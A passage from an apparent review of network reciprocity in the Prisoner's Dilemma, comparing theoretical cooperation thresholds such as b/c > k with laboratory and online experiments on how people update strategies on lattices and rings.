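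Suppose everyone else cooperates fully and one player has level x. Per neighbour it receives b(1 + x)/2 and pays cx(1 + x)/2. Lowering x saves costs but weakens its links to cooperators. At x = 1 its payoff rises with x only if

b > 3c

The same threshold applies if everyone else cooperates at the same lower level. A complete defector among full cooperators earns b/2 instead of b − c, so it does worse once b exceeds 2c. When b is between 2c and 3c, full cooperation is therefore safe from complete defectors but not from players who cooperate slightly less than the rest. On a complete network with equal links, b cancels out and the less cooperative player always earns more.

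Cooperators must also be common enough at the start. If a share w of the population starts at cooperation level 1 and everyone else at 0, the cooperators earn more than the defectors only if w is above c/(b − c), which is 25% when b = 5c. Russell and colleagues prove that average cooperation never falls if b is at least 3c and w lies between c/(b − c) and 1 − c/(b − c).

The population always converges to a single cooperation level. When payoffs have no influence, a population that starts half at 0 and half at 1 ends at 61%. With w strictly inside the proven range, stronger selection raises the final level, which approaches 100% as selection becomes infinitely strong. At any finite strength, players move a little towards neighbours who earn less, so a few defectors in a fully cooperating population lower the level slightly and permanently.

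Random changes in behaviour can make up for this by introducing levels of cooperation that nobody currently has. In a simulation with 11 players, b = 4 and c = 1, the players' levels first converged and then drifted towards full cooperation, but on a complete network they drifted towards defection.

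## Experiments with people on networks

All the thresholds depend on how players revise their strategies, and experimenters can observe how real people do this. In a typical session, each participant occupies a position in a virtual network and decides each round whether to cooperate with all neighbours or with none, as in the models. Participants then see what their neighbours did and usually what those neighbours earned. At the end, they receive money in proportion to their own earnings.

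### How people change strategy on a small lattice

Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010), in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, tried to measure the copying rule directly. They divided 400 students into groups of 16 and placed each group on a 4 × 4 lattice with joined edges, so everyone had four neighbours. The groups played 25 rounds. A player earned €0.30 from mutual cooperation, €0.10 from mutual defection, €0.40 from defecting against a cooperator and nothing from cooperating with a defector. This is a donation game with b = €0.30 and c = €0.10, with €0.10 added to every payoff, so the benefit-to-cost ratio is 3.

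Players in 15 groups kept the same neighbours throughout. In the other 10, the experimenters reshuffled everyone's position before each round. In both cases, about 70% of the players cooperated at the start. Cooperation then declined, and keeping the same neighbours made no significant difference.

To estimate the copying rule, Traulsen and colleagues compared the payoff of each player who had at least one neighbour with the other strategy to that of the most successful such neighbour. The exponential formula of pairwise comparison fitted the switches with β = 1.20 ± 0.25, for payoffs in euros. A player would thus switch with probability 65% if the neighbour had earned €0.50 more, and 35% if the neighbour had earned €0.50 less. Selection this strong is not weak, since cooperating with four neighbours costs €0.40 per round, enough to raise the probability of switching from 50% to 62%. Defectors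 were also more reluctant to switch than cooperators.

The larger departure from the models was spontaneous switching. Cooperators whose four neighbours all cooperated defected in the next round 28% of the time, and defectors surrounded by defectors cooperated 25% of the time. Neighbourhoods made up entirely of cooperators were rare, so the first figure comes from only 45 cases, while the second comes from 1,400.

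Traulsen and colleagues reproduced the decline in cooperation with a simulation in which players either copied the best earner or chose at random. The probability of a random choice fell from 76% at the start to about 30% in the last round. With so much randomness, clusters of cooperators break up quickly, and it hardly matters whether players keep the same neighbours.

Helbing and Yu (2010), in *The Future of Social Experimenting*, suggested that the students may have had a reason to experiment. In their simulations of the game, random switching raised average payoffs over the first 25 rounds. They recommended running experiments for at least 60 rounds, because cooperation can take more than 25 rounds to recover.

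The experiment was also a poor test of whether networks can help cooperation, because the theory predicts that cooperation fails at its benefit-to-cost ratio of 3. For four neighbours, the death–birth rule requires a ratio above 4 in a large population, and the exact formula for 16 players gives a threshold of 7.

### Varying the benefit and the number of neighbours

Rand, Nowak and colleagues designed the experiments in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation* (2014) around the condition b/c > k. They placed participants on a ring and linked each to the nearest one, two or three players on either side, so that each had k = 2, 4 or 6 neighbours. Cooperating cost 10 points per neighbour and gave each neighbour 20, 40 or 60 points. Participants saw their neighbours' choices and payoffs.

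In the first experiment, 109 students at Yale played 50 rounds in groups of about eight, with b/c = 6 and k = 2. Cooperation showed no significant trend when positions were fixed, but it declined when the experimenters reshuffled positions every round. In the second half of the game, cooperation was significantly higher with fixed positions than with reshuffled ones.

The second experiment recruited 1,163 people online, in groups of about 24, for 15 rounds. It covered all nine combinations of the three ratios and the three values of k, with four groups for each. The results, pooled by whether the ratio exceeded k, were as follows:

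- When b/c was above k, cooperation fell at first but showed no significant trend in the second half of the game. When b/c was equal to k or below it, cooperation kept falling.
- In the last round, cooperation was significantly higher above the threshold than at it or below it. There was no significant difference between b/c = k and b/c < k.
- Above the threshold, cooperators had a larger share of cooperating neighbours than defectors did, and defectors did not earn significantly more. At or below it, no such clusters formed, and defectors earned more.
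- In extra groups with b/c above k but reshuffled positions, cooperation declined.

Rand and colleagues controlled for b/c itself, because a high benefit might encourage cooperation whatever the network looks like. The difference in the last round remained but was only just significant (P = 0.047).

The design leaves much of the rule untested. Only three of the nine combinations have b/c above k, and two of those have k = 2. The highest ratio was 6, so no combination with six neighbours exceeded the threshold. Cooperation was "stable" only in the sense that it showed no detectable trend over the last seven rounds, and its level was well short of full cooperation.

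### Ratios above k without lasting cooperation

According to Rand and colleagues, earlier experiments had found no benefit from fixed networks mainly because their ratios were too low for the number of neighbours. For games that are not donation games, they replace b/c with

Q* = (T + R − P − S) / (T + P − R − S)

which equals b/c in the donation game. The condition Q* > k is the test of whether a single cooperator is more likely to take over than a single defector.

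Two experiments satisfy this condition, yet cooperation declined in both. In *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, Grujić and Lenaerts (2020) used a benefit-to-cost ratio of 5 on a 4 × 4 lattice with four neighbours each. They expected between 45% and 60% cooperation, based on the results of Rand and colleagues. The 144 participants played 50 rounds. Cooperation started at 50% and dropped to about 30% within ten rounds, and defectors earned significantly more than cooperators. Grujić and Lenaerts concluded that the condition may need revising. But the theory requires a ratio of 7 in a population of 16, so it does not predict success here either.

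Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012), in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, avoided this problem with much larger networks. They recruited 1,229 students from 42 high schools in Spain and placed 625 on a 25 × 25 lattice with four neighbours each. The other 604 played on an uneven network, where players had between 2 and 16 neighbours. Mutual cooperation paid 7, defecting against a cooperator paid 10, and every other outcome paid 0, so Q* is 5.67.

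Cooperation fell from around 60% to around 30% over about 50 rounds, following almost the same curve on both networks. On the uneven network, players with many neighbours cooperated no more or less than others, although there were too few of them for a precise estimate. When the students played again with reshuffled neighbours, cooperation started at the low level it had already reached. Since the same people played both parts in the same order, this comparison can't separate the effect of reshuffling from that of experience.

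The table compares these experiments with the critical ratio for networks of their size under death–birth updating. It includes a lattice experiment in Madrid that used the same payoffs as Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues did.

| Experiment | Players per network | Neighbours | b/c or Q* | Critical ratio | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues | 16 | 4 | 3 | 7 | Falls |
| Madrid lattice | 169 | 8 | 5.7 | 8.7 | Falls |
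| Grujić and Lenaerts | 16 | 4 | 5 | 7 | Falls |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, lattice | 625 | 4 | 5.7 | 4.04 | Falls |
| Rand and colleagues, laboratory | about 8 | 2 | 6 | 3 | Steady |
| Rand and colleagues, online | about 24 | 2 | 4 and 6 | 2.2 | Steady |
| Rand and colleagues, online | about 24 | 4 | 6 | 5.5 | Steady |

The large lattice is the only one of these where cooperation fell even though the ratio was high enough. Rand and colleagues object that there was only one such network and that high-school students may experiment more than older participants.

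In this game, defecting instead of cooperating gains a player 3 against a cooperator and nothing against a defector. After Ohtsuki and Nowak's correction for death–birth updating, a cooperator earns 7 and a defector earns 7.5 against a cooperator, while a cooperator earns 2.5 and a defector earns 0 against a defector. Full cooperation is therefore unstable even though Q* is above k, and the population should settle at 83% cooperators. Under pairwise comparison, everyone should defect. The observed 30% matches neither prediction.

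### Neighbours' choices or neighbours' payoffs

All the network thresholds based on copying require players to respond to what their neighbours earn. Grujić, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2014), in *A comparative analysis of spatial Prisoner's Dilemma experiments*, tested this assumption on data from three lattice experiments: the one by Traulsen and colleagues, the one in Madrid and the large one in Spain.

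Grujić and colleagues first looked at copy-the-best. Between 63% and 76% of choices matched those of the best earner in the neighbourhood, but this is not strong evidence of copying. The best earner is usually a defector and most players defect most of the time, so many matches occur by chance. When the researchers moved each player's whole sequence of choices to a random position on the lattice, where players could not have been responding to their new neighbours, the number of matches was about the same.

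In their second test, Grujić and colleagues examined the exponential formula, which fitted well only in the data of Traulsen and colleagues. A player's payoff depends strongly on how many of its neighbours cooperate. In the game Traulsen and colleagues used, a cooperator with one cooperating neighbour earns €0.30, while each of its defecting neighbours earns at least €0.70. With three cooperating neighbours, it earns €0.90. A player who reacts only to the number of cooperators will therefore also seem to react to payoffs. When Grujić and colleagues compared only players with the same number of cooperating neighbours, the payoff difference no longer had a detectable effect.

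A rule called moody conditional cooperation fitted all three experiments. Under this rule, people who cooperated in the previous round are more likely to cooperate again if more of their neighbours did. People who defected are less likely to cooperate, and having more cooperating neighbours makes little difference or slightly lowers the probability. In simulations, players who followed this rule produced data that looked like the exponential formula, but the reverse was not true.

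If people behave this way, the condition b/c > k is no longer justified, because it assumes that players copy neighbours who earn more. In *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity*, Gracia-Lázaro, Cuesta and colleagues (2012) simulated a mixture of cooperators, defectors and moody conditional cooperators, and found the same level of cooperation on very different networks as in a well-mixed population. The large experiment later confirmed this result.

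Cimini and Sánchez (2014), in *How evolution affects network reciprocity in Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that the result does not depend on this particular behaviour. They simulated seven update rules on several kinds of network, including two from real data. The network affected cooperation when players compared payoffs with their neighbours, but not when they copied a random neighbour, adjusted towards the best reply or learned from their own payoffs.

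Grujić and Lenaerts tested whether seeing neighbours' payoffs changes how people play. In five of their nine groups, players saw what their neighbours had earned, and in the other four they saw only what their neighbours had done. Overall cooperation and earnings did not differ significantly, but players who saw payoffs responded more strongly to them when switching between cooperation and defection. According to their regression, a payoff difference of 10 points raised the odds of switching by about 30% when players could not see payoffs and by about 90% when they could. The information mostly encouraged people to copy successful defectors or to continue defecting.

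People therefore seem to respond to payoffs if they see them, contrary to what Grujić and colleagues concluded. However, the regression treats every decision as independent, although the decisions came from only nine groups whose members influenced one another. This makes the effect look more certain than it is.

### Reciprocity instead of copying

Fixed neighbours also let people reward and punish one another. Dercole, Della Rossa and Piccardi (2018) argue in *Rethinking network reciprocity over social ties* that networks support cooperation in this way, rather than through people copying successful neighbours. They point out that copying a neighbour is often a mistake, because the neighbour's success may depend on who that neighbour is connected to. For example, a defector who copies a cooperator in a cluster of cooperators can end up as a cooperator surrounded mostly by defectors.

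In their model, cooperators stop playing for a while with any neighbour who has exploited them, then try again. Defectors always defect. Now and then a player revises its strategy by estimating what it would earn over its next rounds as a cooperator and as a defector, and chooses the better option. If players look only one round ahead, they defect. If they look very far ahead, a player with k neighbours, k_C of whom cooperate, chooses cooperation if

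b/c > 1 + (k/k_C)·P/(1 − P)

where P is the long-run probability that a cooperator and a permanent defector play in a given round. When players revise with a small probability δ per round, P is slightly below √δ.

Suppose players revise once in 100 rounds on average. A player with four neighbours, one of whom cooperates, needs a benefit-to-cost ratio b/c of about 1.4 to cooperate, and one with eight neighbours needs about 1.8. This threshold rises with the number of neighbours k, as in the condition b/c > k, but is much lower than k. Shorter horizons raise the threshold. If b/c is above the threshold for the player with the most neighbours, cooperation spreads from any two neighbouring cooperators to the whole network.

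However, the stability of full cooperation does not depend on the number of neighbours, k. A lone defector among cooperators has k_C = k, so for any k it switches back if b/c is above about 1.1. The number of neighbours matters mainly when cooperators are rare. The experiments of Rand and colleagues started with many cooperators, so this formula does not explain why the outcome depended on k.

Rand and colleagues suggest another way reciprocity could lead to their condition. When b/c is above k, a cooperator with just one cooperating neighbour receives b and pays kc, so it still does better than if everyone defected. People who cooperate as long as they don't lose by it would then continue even if all their other neighbours defected. At b/c = 3 with four neighbours, they would need at least two cooperating neighbours.

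The reshuffled groups don't show whether clusters or reciprocity sustained cooperation, because reshuffling destroys both. Rand and colleagues point out that cooperation declined at or below the threshold even though people had the same neighbours throughout, so repeated contact alone is not enough. Reciprocity could still be the cause if it requires a higher ratio when players have more neighbours. A more informative experiment would keep b/c above k and the neighbours fixed, but hide what the neighbours earn. Cooperation should decline if clusters of successful cooperators sustain it, and last if reciprocity does. Grujić and Lenaerts hid payoffs, but at a ratio too low for their population size, where cooperation declined either way.

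Dercole and colleagues also propose letting people treat each neighbour differently. In most experiments, a player who wants to punish one defector must defect against everyone, including cooperators, who may then defect too. In *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011) found that participants who could choose their partners tended to break links with defectors and form new ones with cooperators. Cooperation stayed high when they could change links often, and failed when they rarely could.

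### Exploration and "full" cooperation

A fully cooperative group of people would not stay that way, because some people switch to defection even when everyone around them cooperates.

Rand and colleagues found that, above their threshold, cooperators with only cooperating neighbours defected 5.1% of the time. At that rate, a group of 24 who all cooperate has a 28% chance of all cooperating again in the next round. At the 28% rate that Traulsen and colleagues measured, a group of 16 has a chance of about 0.5%. In practice, then, the relevant test is whether average cooperation stays high.

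Exploration also raises the benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) that cooperators need, because a defector who appears inside a cluster of cooperators exploits its members. Rand and colleagues calculate that a switching rate of 5.1% raises the threshold from 2 to 3.35 for two neighbours and from 4 to 4.99 for four. Their three combinations with b/c above k still exceed the higher thresholds. *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks* (2014) models players who follow moody conditional cooperation, with parameters that evolve. On lattices with death–birth updating, even a small rate of random changes to these parameters made cooperation unstable. Of the update rules tested, only reinforcement learning, in which people repeat actions that paid better than they had hoped, reproduced all the experimental results.

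The models usually treat exploration as a constant, but in the experiments it depended on the game:

| | Cooperators among cooperators who defect | Defectors among defectors who cooperate | Share of cooperators if people only switched at these rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| b/c above k | 5.1% | 17.4% | 77% |
| b/c equal to k or below | 14.1% | 15.7% | 53% |

The last column shows what would happen if people ignored their neighbours and switched at the measured rates. Cooperation would still be much higher above the threshold than below it. Some of the effect that Rand and colleagues observed may therefore come from people deciding that cooperation is worth continuing, which a copying rule with a fixed error rate leaves out. Rand and colleagues similarly suggest that the students in the experiment of Traulsen and colleagues switched so often because they correctly judged that cooperation would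 not benefit them there.
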